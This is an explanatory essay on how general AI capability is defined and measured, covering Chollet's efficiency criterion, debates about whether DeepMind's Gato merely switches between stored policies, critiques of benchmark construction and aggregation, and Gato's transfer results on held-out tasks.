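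Chollet describes two ways developers can "buy" a score. One is to build in knowledge, as when an engineer does all the thinking needed to solve a type of IQ-test item and writes the solution as a program. The other is to add training data. His example is a table that pairs each situation with the right action. When a new situation comes up, the software finds the most similar stored one and copies its action.

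Suppose $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 describe each situation, and a stored action remains correct as long as each number stays within the same tenth of the scale. A table of stored actions needs $10^d$ entries to cover every situation, which is 100 for two numbers, a million for six and ten billion for ten. Adding entries raises the score from 0 to 100% but doesn't improve the ability to generalise, because each entry covers only one small cell. Developers can generate as many examples of a video game as they can pay for, so they can raise skill at the game to almost any level this way without getting closer to a general system.

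In 2019 Chollet thought deep learning was doing roughly this. OpenAI Five, a system for the battle game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the more than 100 characters in the game, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

In his view, adding more tasks does not help if developers know the list in advance, because they can still train for each task. The collections he criticised on these grounds included the Arcade Learning Environment (the set of Atari games that DeepMind later used for Gato) and SuperGLUE (which OpenAI later used for GPT-3).

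### Efficiency as the measure

Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system turns what it has into new skills. The measure applies to some chosen range of tasks, the scope, and takes three things into account:

- Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task, whether evolution or an engineer put the knowledge there.
- Experience is the practice or data it gets on the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the situations in the test differ from those it has already met.

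If two systems start with similar priors and get similar practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent, though the skill itself is only the output of the learning process.

He distinguishes several degrees of generalisation. A classifier that sorts unseen photos of cats and dogs generalises locally, because the task is familiar even though the photos are new. A robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would generalise broadly, across a category of related tasks and in situations its designers had not foreseen. Extreme generalisation covers new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he attributed it only to humans and perhaps some other animals. On this scale, Gato's success at stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes is local, because its training data included stacking.

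People also train for most of what they do well, and nobody calls a surgeon's skill fake because it took years of practice. Chollet's definition allows for this because it takes the amount of practice into account. Someone who plays Dota 2 for eight hours a day over ten years has about 3.3 years of play, or 1/13,500 of what OpenAI Five had. Even if twenty years of ordinary life count as practice at seeing and planning, OpenAI Five had more than 2,000 times as much. People also inherit something from evolution, but Chollet argues that it can't be much. He adopts a list from developmental psychology of four kinds of innate expectation, about objects, agents, small numbers and space, which many other animals share.

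The definition is hard to apply because someone has to measure a system's priors and experience. For a network trained on a large part of the web, nobody knows how much of that text is relevant to a given test. The scope is also a choice. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all environments and considers only tasks within human experience, which is reasonable but leaves him with much the same problem of deciding which tasks to include. He designed his own benchmark, the ARC puzzles (unrelated to the science exam that GPT-3 took), so that solving them should need only the four innate kinds of knowledge. He also grants that a plain skill score is the right measure when the task is all anyone wants from the system. For example, a warehouse operator with a fixed list of 600 jobs has no reason to care how a robot acquired the skills to do them.

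### Whether Gato switches between stored policies

Gato seems to fit this criticism well, since it learned by copying agents that could already do the tasks. In *Gato's Generalisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Sourbut (2022) called Gato "multi-purpose" and judged it no more general than the collection of experts it came from. He wrote that he was deliberately playing devil's advocate and that his considered view might differ.

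Sourbut thought that Gato might be a good new technique for distillation, which means training one network to reproduce what other trained networks do. He speculated that it works much like the machine with a selector. Text, images and joint readings enter the network in different forms and arrangements, so each kind of task produces a recognisable pattern in the token sequence. Early layers could detect this pattern, and later layers could then run whatever they had learned for that task, largely separately from the rest. He considered the separate storage the most speculative part. He expected related tasks to share good ways of representing their inputs, but not a general ability to plan. DeepMind had also made the selector's work easy by including a demonstration of the task in Gato's prompt at test time.

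Sourbut doubted that fitting so many games into one network of Gato's size was much of an achievement. He compared Gato with DQN, an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from the screen and score alone, using a new network for each game. By his count, the later version of DQN needed little more than a million parameters per game, about a thousandth of Gato's total. Its input was only the last four frames, while Gato's window holds around 50. It also used a quarter of the game experience of each specialist whose Atari play Gato copied, though that figure may partly reflect a difference in units, since DQN chose an action only once every four frames and researchers count experience in both frames and actions.

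He did not compare how well the two systems played, so the comparison can't show that DQN was the better design, but it does help in judging whether Gato had room for separate policies. Gato's 1.18 billion parameters come to nearly two million for each of its 604 tasks, which is more than a whole DQN has. Gato probably needed less room than one DQN per task, because DeepMind recorded all 254 DeepMind Lab levels from a single agent that was trained on only 18 tasks. Gato could therefore have stored its skills separately, but this doesn't show that it did.

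A plot in DeepMind's paper seems to support the switching idea. The team averaged the activity in the network's middle layer over stretches of each of 11 tasks, then projected the averages into two dimensions. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks from the same domain lay near one another. Even a task that DeepMind had kept out of training formed a cluster beside a related one.

The clusters are weaker evidence than they look. Any network that plays two different games has to represent which one it is playing, whether or not it uses a common method for both. An Atari screen also looks nothing like a robot's camera image, so averages over each would probably fall into separate clusters even if the same machinery processed both. Related tasks could be close together because they share machinery, or just because their images are similar. Projections of this kind preserve near neighbours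 well but distort larger distances, so the gaps between clusters mean little.

Sourbut proposed sharper tests. One is to train a simple classifier to identify the task from the activations at each layer, and see how early it succeeds and whether identification suddenly becomes easy at some depth. Researchers could then discard most of the activations, or keep only the sign of each value, and check whether the classifier still works. They could also look for directions in the activations that mark particular tasks. He also wanted more than four held-out tasks, perhaps including more than one Atari game, and ideally a demonstration on tasks unlike anything in the training data. He wrote that any meaningful success on that last kind of task would substantially change his mind.

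The classifier tests share a weakness with the plot, because a classifier may be able to read a tag that the network doesn't use to switch between policies. A more informative test would change the tag, leave the screen the same and see whether Gato starts to act as if it were in a different game. Another test could disable the parts of the network that are most active in one game. If Gato stores its policies separately, performance should drop mostly in that game.

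### The storage folder

A machine-learning researcher who largely agreed with Sourbut put the criticism more bluntly in a comment on another LessWrong post, *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI* (2022). The researcher compared Gato to a cloud storage folder that holds all the specialist models, plus a short script that picks which one to run.

On this view, prompting Gato amounts to choosing a file, and a human still has to fine-tune something for a new task. Adding text to the training data is like uploading a poor language model to the same folder, where "it just sits there". The researcher also asked why one wouldn't fine-tune the specialist closest to a new task, since DeepMind first needed the specialists to get training data for Gato. Unless Gato beats this simpler method, there is little reason to train it.

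Another commenter objected that the specialists are often unavailable. The recordings may come from people, or from agents that someone has since deleted. In robotics, they may come from an agent that relied on the hidden state of a simulator and therefore can't run on a real robot. In all these cases, a network can learn from the recordings, but there is no usable specialist to put in the folder. This answers the practical question well, but it does little to support Gato's claim to generality, because the network is still copying recordings.

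An imitator can in principle do better than the experts it copies. According to a comment on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer for non-specialists, it can leave out an expert's random mistakes and combine one player's strong opening with another's strong endgame. A folder of separate files could do neither. But Gato mostly performed worse than its specialists, so the 2022 results give little sign that this happened much.

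In one respect, the folder comparison makes Gato look better than it was. Adding a file to a folder leaves the other files unchanged, but Gato played Atari much worse than the network of the same size that DeepMind trained on Atari alone. Fitting many tasks into one set of weights apparently reduced performance. The critic's opponents in the thread pointed out that the comparison would fail if learning some tasks made Gato better at others. The critic replied that Gato's fine-tuning results mostly showed gains from closely related tasks, which ordinary training on a few similar tasks would also provide.

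### Marcus and "Alt Intelligence"

Gary Marcus's objection to Gato was part of a broader attack on scaling. The Decoder reports that he called this line of research "Alt Intelligence" because it uses huge amounts of data, often taken from human behaviour, "as a substitute for intelligence", rather than trying to solve problems in ways related to human intelligence. He called the belief that bigger models are enough "Scaling-Uber-Alles". He thought the hubris of expecting the method to produce general intelligence was new, but the method itself was not.

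The complaint that these systems work differently from people may be true, but it doesn't show that they lack generality, since a machine could be general in its own way. The separate complaint that they mix brilliant answers with absurd ones does count against generality, at least in the sense of being reliable on easy tasks.

This second complaint rests on mistakes, so Marcus's evidence from 2022 loses some of its force whenever a newer model stops making them. Chollet's argument does not depend on mistakes. He would deny that a table with every cell filled is intelligent, even though it makes none, so even a perfect score on a familiar benchmark would not weaken his argument. He did allow in 2019 that methods based on deep learning might turn out to generalise more strongly than he expected. But he held that establishing this would also require measuring how much data and built-in knowledge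 the high scores had taken, so by his standard the high scores of 2026 are not enough on their own.

### Whether the charge fits GPT-3

OpenAI gave GPT-3 no labelled list of tasks and no specialist translator or quiz player to copy, so there is no obvious set of training tasks to compare its abilities with. But web text is full of translations, quizzes and worked sums, so its training data still included unlabelled examples of these tasks. About half a year before GPT-3 came out, Chollet had already counted outside knowledge from pre-training among the things that make benchmarks like SuperGLUE easy to game.

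GPT-3's arithmetic fits his suspicion in part. There are roughly a million possible three-digit additions and ten billion five-digit ones, so the same amount of text covers a share of the five-digit sums about 10,000 times smaller. A system that generalises only close to its examples should do well on short sums and badly on long ones, as GPT-3 did. But GPT-3 got most three-digit additions right, although Brown and colleagues found almost none of them in the training text. Copying the answer to the most similar stored sum would also have failed, since the answer to 412 + 305 is wrong for 413 + 305, so GPT-3 must have had at least a partial method for addition.

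The puzzle with stray symbols between letters is harder for the critics to explain. OpenAI's team made it up, and GPT-3 got much better at it when the prompt included more examples. This looks like what Chollet asks for, a new skill gained from very little experience. A sceptic can answer that GPT-3 could already spell, and that it never learned to read words backwards however many examples the prompt included.

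How efficiently GPT-3 learned depends on what one counts as the learner. In Chollet's formal scheme, an "intelligent system" learns during a training phase and produces a "skill program", which then takes the test without further help from the system that made it. If the intelligent system is OpenAI's whole training procedure, the finished network is the skill program, and the 300 billion tokens of text count as experience. If the finished network is itself the learner, the prompt is its training phase, and the same 300 billion tokens become priors. Chollet's measure accounts for both priors and experience, so it includes the training text either way. But only the second reading counts GPT-3's use of a few dozen examples in the prompt as learning, and one could not predict that part of its behaviour from a record of its training.

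Defenders of language models argue that being trained to predict text does not mean a model can only repeat it. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that next-token training shapes what a model produces but does not settle how it works inside, and that there is some evidence that models learn general algorithms. Gwern goes further in *Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that small networks on small datasets learn surface patterns or memorise, but that sufficiently hard and varied problems can force a network into real learning. Training on many tasks then builds useful priors, so the next task takes less data.

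A plausible reason for this is that one solution serving several tasks takes up less of a limited network than several separate ones, so training has some tendency to find it when the tasks have something in common. If Gwern is right, training on many tasks is one way to get the efficiency that Chollet wants, and the machine with a selector is a poor model of what large networks do. But Gato's losses on Atari suggest that sharing weights can also hurt performance, and we can't tell in advance from this argument which effect will be larger.

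## The view that no list of tasks can measure general capability

Chollet thought researchers were using the wrong tests, and he designed one he considered better. Others doubt that any test of general capability could work, however carefully designed. They object to using a list of tasks at all, so their objection would apply even to a system that had seen nothing like the test in training.

### The museum of everything

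*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares a museum in a 1974 picture book to the benchmarks that AI researchers use as measures of general ability. In the book, Grover of *Sesame Street* visits a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. It has a room of carrots, a room for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Like the museum, each benchmark is a finite set of things that somebody picked, with a name that implies much wider coverage.

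Their two main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), the predecessor of the SuperGLUE tests that GPT-3 took. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, collected 30 proposals, and ruled many out because of licences, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, an existing database of English words, so they range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

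SuperGLUE has four tests of question answering, two of whether one statement follows from another, one of word meanings and one of pronouns. Half of GPT-3's SuperGLUE average therefore depended on answering questions, while its failure on word meanings counted for one eighth. These proportions result from which tests were included, not from a theory of what it takes to understand English.

Raji and colleagues conclude that benchmarks presented as measures of general capability lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits like personality, which nobody can observe directly. For example, GSM8K, a widely used set of maths problems, is meant to measure mathematical reasoning in several steps. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and its metric is the share of answers that exactly match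 the key. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve school maths problems. It is evidence that the model can reason only to the extent that such problems represent reasoning as a whole, which can't be determined from the score.

Raji and colleagues accept narrow benchmarks. Shared tests of speech recognition and machine translation, which spread from the 1980s, measured something close to what their sponsors wanted a computer to do. They object when people read a score as a sign of general ability, as Microsoft did in January 2021 when it called its DeBERTa model's SuperGLUE result "an important milestone toward general AI". Adding more tests would not help, in their view, because no collection of tests, however large, can cover everything in the world. They would rather researchers analysed a system's errors, or wrote test items that systematically probe one kind of weakness.

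A benchmark's finite size is by itself a weak argument that it can't measure general capability. A good poll of only 1,000 voters usually comes within about three percentage points of the whole electorate, because the pollster knows who belongs to the electorate and picks people at random. Nobody has a register of all tasks to pick from, and benchmark designers often take whatever is available. The stronger argument is therefore about how tasks are selected, and part of it is a factual claim about how researchers make benchmarks.

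### How researchers make benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues, including Raji, checked this on a large scale in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed an existing one. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
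|---|---|
| A definition of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Evidence or argument that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Only made-up tasks | 28.5% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| At least some items from random sampling | 17.1% |
| Items from random sampling only | 7.0% |
| Items only from datasets that were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Error estimates or statistical tests when comparing models | 16.0% |

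Where a paper did define the ability, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. How the questions are sampled matters just as much. AIME, for example, is a maths exam that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A test made from AIME questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

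These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers judging the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some influential ones. It found poor practice but did not show that good practice is impossible. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for better benchmarks and call GSM8K "generally valid" for grade-school maths. They are more hopeful than Raji was in 2021, but about measuring particular abilities rather than general capability.

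Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the labels more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. But accuracy scores on BBQ, a common test of social bias, ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks John may be biased or may just be reasoning badly.

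Desai and colleagues also compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to answer harmful requests, and found that two tests were more likely to rank models similarly if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a subject. The rankings barely distinguished "knowledge" tests from "reasoning" tests, possibly because both depend on the same ability. Either way, the number of benchmarks may overstate how many different things they measure.

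### Testing for one job

In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should stop trying to measure general capability when deciding where to use a model. They doubt that existing benchmarks can show broad capabilities "even when aggregated". They want a separate profession of "model metrology", named after the science of measurement, whose members would build tests for particular uses.

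One example is the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In a laboratory puzzle about which of two meals to eat first, wrasses found the best strategy faster than chimpanzees and one researcher's four-year-old daughter. The puzzle resembles the wrasse's daily work of deciding which larger fish to clean first. Anyone building a robot wrasse would test it on that work, not on translating text.

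Their other example is a chatbot that promised an Air Canada customer a bereavement discount the airline did not offer. A Canadian court made the airline pay. Saxon and colleagues presume that the chatbot ran on a GPT model, and they doubt that any general benchmark could have predicted this mistake. But the airline could have tested for it. The researchers suggest having a second language model play difficult customers, such as a prankster or an angry stranded traveller, while software checks each reply against the airline's written policy. Such a test produces new conversations every time, so a model can't pass by memorising them.

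A test like this is still a sample, since nobody can list every conversation a customer might start. It is better because someone at the airline knows what the job involves and can say which replies are unacceptable. That helps less with a model whose developer will sell it for thousands of purposes, many of them unknown at release. Saxon and colleagues grant that people use language models as "everything systems" and reasonably want to know how capable the models are overall, but their proposal does not meet that need.

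### Recounting Gato's 604 tasks

Even when the test results are fixed, someone has to decide what counts as a separate task. DeepMind's total of 604 combines eight datasets of text and images with 596 control tasks from 16 environments. The simulated world DeepMind Lab supplies 254 of the control tasks, and another 110 are variants of one collection, the DeepMind Control Suite. Those 110 consist of 30 tasks in which the agent receives the state of the simulation as numbers, 28 in which it sees images, and 26 in each of two randomised versions.

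By contrast, Gato's task list has a single entry for MassiveText, a huge collection of web pages, books, news articles and code. Everything GPT-3 did on its 42 benchmarks, from translation to arithmetic, would fall within that entry, so GPT-3 would have only one task by DeepMind's count. If DeepMind had divided text as finely as OpenAI did, Gato's list would have had 42 text entries instead of one.

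The table shows each part's share of the whole, counted three ways. The last column shows the share of Gato's training sequences that came from each source.

| Part of Gato's list | Share of 604 tasks | Share of 24 datasets | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab | 42.1% | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| Control Suite, four versions | 18.2% | 16.7% | 17.8% |
| Atari, two sets of games | 13.1% | 8.3% | 19.5% |
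| Stacking with the real robot arm | 0.2% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| MassiveText | 0.2% | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| All eight text and image datasets | 1.3% | 33.3% | 14.7% |

The headline number in DeepMind's paper is a count of tasks, but the chart showing that larger models do better averages scores within each control environment and then across environments. In that chart, all 254 DeepMind Lab levels together weigh as much as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that is one task. Both methods are reasonable, but they can rank two systems differently.

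Suppose agent A scores 90% on every DeepMind Lab level and 30% on everything else, while agent B scores 30% on DeepMind Lab and 60% on everything else. These scores are invented, but the task and environment counts are Gato's.

| | Mean over 596 tasks | Mean over 16 environments | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 55.6% | 33.8% | 254 | 254 |
| Agent B | 47.2% | 58.1% | 342 | 0 |

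A leads on the mean over tasks and B on the mean over environments. Counting tasks above a threshold puts B ahead at 50% and A ahead at 70%. If $w$ is the weight of DeepMind Lab in an average, A leads when

$$90w+30(1-w)>30w+60(1-w),$$

which means when $w$ is more than one third. DeepMind Lab has 42.6% of the control tasks and 6.25% of the environments, so the two methods fall on opposite sides of that line. Weighting each environment by its complexity, as Legg and Hutter proposed, would give an answer in principle, but nobody can calculate it.

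### What a score of 50% can mean

DeepMind's best-known result for Gato is that it scored above 50% of a specialist's score on over 450 of 604 tasks. Both the threshold and the comparison to specialists leave out information. The threshold treats 51% and 99% as the same. It makes Gato look much stronger on Meta-World, where it passed all but one task, than on the Control Suite tasks with numerical input, where it passed 21 of 30. But very few of the Meta-World scores were above 90%, so Gato was usually good there but rarely as good as the specialist.

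The 604 tasks also include text and image datasets, which Gato had no way to pass. The 50% threshold applies only to simulated control tasks, because the datasets have no specialist player to compare with. Leaving out the datasets and the real robot arm raises Gato's share by only about one percentage point, but "450 of 604" includes no evidence about language.

The comparison with a specialist makes every score depend on how good the specialist was. In the earlier example, 160 points counted as 50% because random play earned 20 and the specialist 300. If DeepMind had trained a weaker specialist that earned 180, the same play would score 87.5%, and measured against a person who earns 1,000, it would score 14%. In seven Atari games, the specialist played worse than the average person, so an agent that scored 100% in one of those games would too.

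Putting all tasks on one percentage scale also makes them look more comparable than they are, and averaging the scores treats a percentage point as equally important on every task. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while checking whether a mushroom is safe to eat may require 99% or more. For a robot arm that stacks blocks, a 50% success rate means that half the attempts fail. In a video game, a score of 50% might mean that the agent always clears the first level and never the second.

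### Why variety makes a ranking unstable

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that a long list of tasks evens out such accidents, as it is supposed to. The paper treats a benchmark as an election, with the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Some benchmarks average each model's scores across the tasks, while others, including HELM, a large collection of tests for language models, use only the order in which the models rank on each task.

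For rankings, they adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. With at least three tasks and three models, and with any pattern of rankings possible, no method of combining the rankings can do all of the following:

- put one model above another whenever every task does;
- prevent any single task from deciding the result alone;
- keep the order of two models the same regardless of which other models take part.

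HELM's method fails on the last point. It compares models in pairs on each task and ranks them by how often they win. In Zhang and Hardt's example, four tasks rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3, three tasks rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each, and model 3 has seven. A fourth model is then added that loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but beats model 1 on three. Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, although the first three models' results against each other haven't changed. A developer could therefore lose first place because someone else released a weaker model. (The paper gives model 1 17 wins, an error that doesn't affect the order.)

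A related weakness of averages is that two equally weighted tests have unequal influence if one separates the models more widely than the other. For example, if model X scores 90% and 55% on two tests of yes-or-no questions, and model Y scores 60% and 80%, X has the higher average, 72.5% to 70%. If half the answers in the first test's key are then replaced with coin flips, both models get about half of those items right, so their scores on that test fall to about 70% and 55%. Each model still leads on the same test as before, but Y now has the higher average, 67.5% to 62.5%, because the noise has narrowed X's lead on the first test.

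To see how common the problem is, Zhang and Hardt measured the diversity of real benchmarks, meaning how much their tasks disagree about the order of the models:

$$\text{diversity}=1-\frac{12}{n^2(m^3-m)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(R_i-\bar R\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $m$ is the number of models, $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over all tasks, and $\bar R$ is the average of those sums. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the disagreements between tasks cancel out completely. They also measured sensitivity, which is how far the final ranking can move under changes like the ones above that don't alter the order of the existing models on any task.

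Among seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. None achieved a better trade-off between diversity and sensitivity than a straight line between two useless extremes: a single task copied many times and a set of tasks that rank models at random.

This trade-off is a problem for broad benchmarks, because the reason to include many tasks is to add variety. Adding tasks that agree with each other changes the final ranking little, while adding tasks that disagree can make it depend on arbitrary details. However, sensitivity measures the largest shift that changing those details can cause, not a typical one, and the trade-off is a pattern observed in 18 benchmarks rather than a theorem.

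### Letting a theory choose the list

Raji and colleagues wrote that they would expect a real test of general ability to choose its tasks systematically, or from a theory of the abilities involved. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to meet that expectation. It defines AGI as AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each of them. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which it describes as the best-tested model of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory over about a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory puts a general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper's co-authors include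 Kevin McGrew, who helped to formulate the theory, and Gary Marcus.

The definition has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
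| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The best argument for this approach is that the theory includes memory storage whether or not a dataset for it exists. A benchmark made of separate questions can't show that a model forgets a conversation by the next day, and a designer who works from available datasets may never think to check. Hendrycks and colleagues also define their tasks in words and treat particular datasets as examples, so solving a dataset doesn't automatically count as having the ability. This makes the definition harder to game but more dependent on the grader's judgment. They accept that different graders could give different scores.

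However, the theory doesn't determine the list as firmly as it seems to. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew's table has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and several kinds of bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical ones because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or muscles. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory, but its measure of generality keeps only five domains and gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, because the body is important in human thought. On that scale, a chatbot with no body can't score above 50%.

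It is also unclear what the human tests measure in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, treats this as an open question that the theory's success with people can't answer. For example, recalling a short list of digits tests a person's working memory because the person has to hold the digits in mind, but a language model only needs to copy them from its context window. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory in text, but this may be weak evidence of what it could keep track of during a long piece of work. Factor analysis also works from differences between people, so it can easily miss an ability that nearly all adults have to the same degree, and a machine might lack that ability.

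### Whether equal weights solve the problem

Hendrycks and colleagues give every domain 10% to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Even equal weights depend on a decision about what counts as one domain. The next table recalculates the totals from the published scores, changing only how the abilities are divided and weighted.

| Way of dividing the abilities | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
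|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains, as published | 27.0% | 57.0% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged into one domain | 27.8% | 61.1% |
| Memory storage split into its three parts | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics split into its five parts | 30.7% | 69.3% |
| Five physical abilities added, with a score of zero | 18.0% | 38.0% |
| Four mental domains at half the weight, with zero for sensorimotor ability | 12.5% | 38.8% |

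Some of these versions are more plausible than others. In the theory, algebra and geometry are parts of a broader ability, which is a reason not to split mathematics. Merging the two kinds of memory is quite reasonable, since McGrew's table lists storage and retrieval as one ability. Merging them changes GPT-5's score by only four points. The large differences come from including the body. The last row uses the weights from *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, with GPT-5's scores for mathematics, reasoning, vision, and reading and writing substituted for scores in that paper's four mental domains. The theory therefore gives some protection against arbitrary splitting, but it doesn't establish whether general intelligence includes the use of a body.

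The weights within the domains are unequal. In the reasoning domain, working out a rule from examples is worth 4% and planning 1%. Factor analysis of human test results doesn't supply these weights, so someone had to choose them.

Adding up domain scores also lets a high score in one domain make up for a zero in another, whatever fixed weights are used. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that the average can therefore make a system look broadly capable when it lacks something essential. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. If that comparison is right, a sum is the wrong formula. Multiplying the domain scores would fit it better, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, so the measure would show no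 progress between them.

GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains and better in seven, so no weighting of those domains can put GPT-4 ahead. The claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI is much less secure, because that number depends on choices the theory leaves open. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total, which lets readers see where a system fails. But anyone choosing between two systems with different strengths still has to decide how much each domain matters.

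## Whether training on many tasks teaches a system to learn new ones

How to count and weight tasks matters less if training on many of them makes a system better at learning others. Researchers can test this by training one network on a broad mixture of tasks and another on something narrower, then giving both the same small amount of practice on a task that neither has seen. The gain on one task from training on others is called transfer, and it is negative if that training makes performance worse. If Gato only switches between stored policies, as Sourbut suspected, training on hundreds of other tasks should do little to help it learn a new one.

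### Gato on four held-out tasks

DeepMind excluded four tasks from Gato's training data: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, an assembly task for a simulated robot arm, collecting apples in the right order in DeepMind Lab, and the Atari game Boxing. Gato did train on other tasks from the same families.

To save computing power, the researchers used a 364-million-parameter version of Gato rather than the full-sized model. They pretrained one copy on all the data, one on only data from the held-out task's family, and one on only text and images. A fourth copy started from random weights. They then fine-tuned all four on between 1 and 1,000 demonstration episodes of the held-out task. They chose fine-tuning because, in early trials on new environments, including a demonstration in the prompt had not significantly improved Gato's performance.

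| Held-out task | All data | Own family only | Text and images only | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Best | Second | No better than no pretraining | Baseline |
| Assembly | Best, by a smaller margin | Second | Worse than no pretraining | Baseline |
| Apples in order | No better than own family only | Close to the maximum score | Better than no pretraining | Baseline |
| Boxing | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining | Best |

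The comparison between the "all data" and "own family only" networks tests the effect of breadth, because both had practised related tasks but only the first had also seen everything else. The extra data clearly helped with the pole task and helped a little with assembly. It made no visible difference on the apples task, where the network trained only on DeepMind Lab was already close to the maximum of 19 points and had little left to gain. That network had also practised on 254 other levels, more than 200 of which use almost the same map, so the held-out level may not have been very new to it.

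In Boxing, every kind of pretraining either hurt performance or failed to improve it. DeepMind suggested that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. That is plausible for a network that had seen only photographs and text, but the one trained on other Atari games did no better. A better explanation may be the earlier finding that Atari games differ so much in appearance, controls and strategy that skill at one rarely carries over to another.

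The pole result is some evidence against the simplest version of the switching hypothesis, because a machine that stores every policy separately would gain nothing from training on unrelated tasks. Pretraining on text and images did not help on the pole task, so the gain is not just a matter of any pretraining giving the weights a better starting point.

Gains on two of the four tasks show that such gains are possible but not guaranteed. Four tasks are too few to estimate with much precision how often they occur. Even if the four were a random sample from a large pool, gains on two would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. They were not a random sample, and all four closely resembled tasks in the training data, so the experiment doesn't test what happens with a wholly new kind of task.

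### The stacking test and the specialists

Gato's most striking result on a new task came from the real robot arm. In all its stacking data, the arm put a red block on a blue one. DeepMind changed the goal to blue on green, using block shapes that were also missing from the training data, and a person steered the arm through 500 demonstrations in two hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated demonstrations, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. This network usually moved the arm towards the blue block and sometimes lifted the block onto the green one, but almost never left a stable stack.

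This shows very large transfer, but not that breadth caused it. Gato had already learned from about 15,000 successful stacks on the real arm and 387,000 in simulation, and now mainly had to learn which colours to pick. The experiment didn't include a network pretrained only on stacking. DeepMind did test one in simulation, on the standard red-on-blue task with new shapes, and it did best overall. With one demonstration of the new shapes, it matched a strong specialist that had learned from 35,000 episodes. A version pretrained only on the Control Suite also beat the version trained on everything, both before fine-tuning and after a lot of it. DeepMind concluded that Gato may not have been using what it learned from text when it adapted to the robot.

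Gato adapted quickly to new shapes. With 10 episodes, the full-sized version matched the agent that had supplied the demonstrations, and with 100 or 1,000 it outperformed that agent. Larger versions needed fewer episodes than smaller ones. But given the simulation results, training on hundreds of thousands of stacking examples probably contributed more to this than training on Atari or picture captions did.

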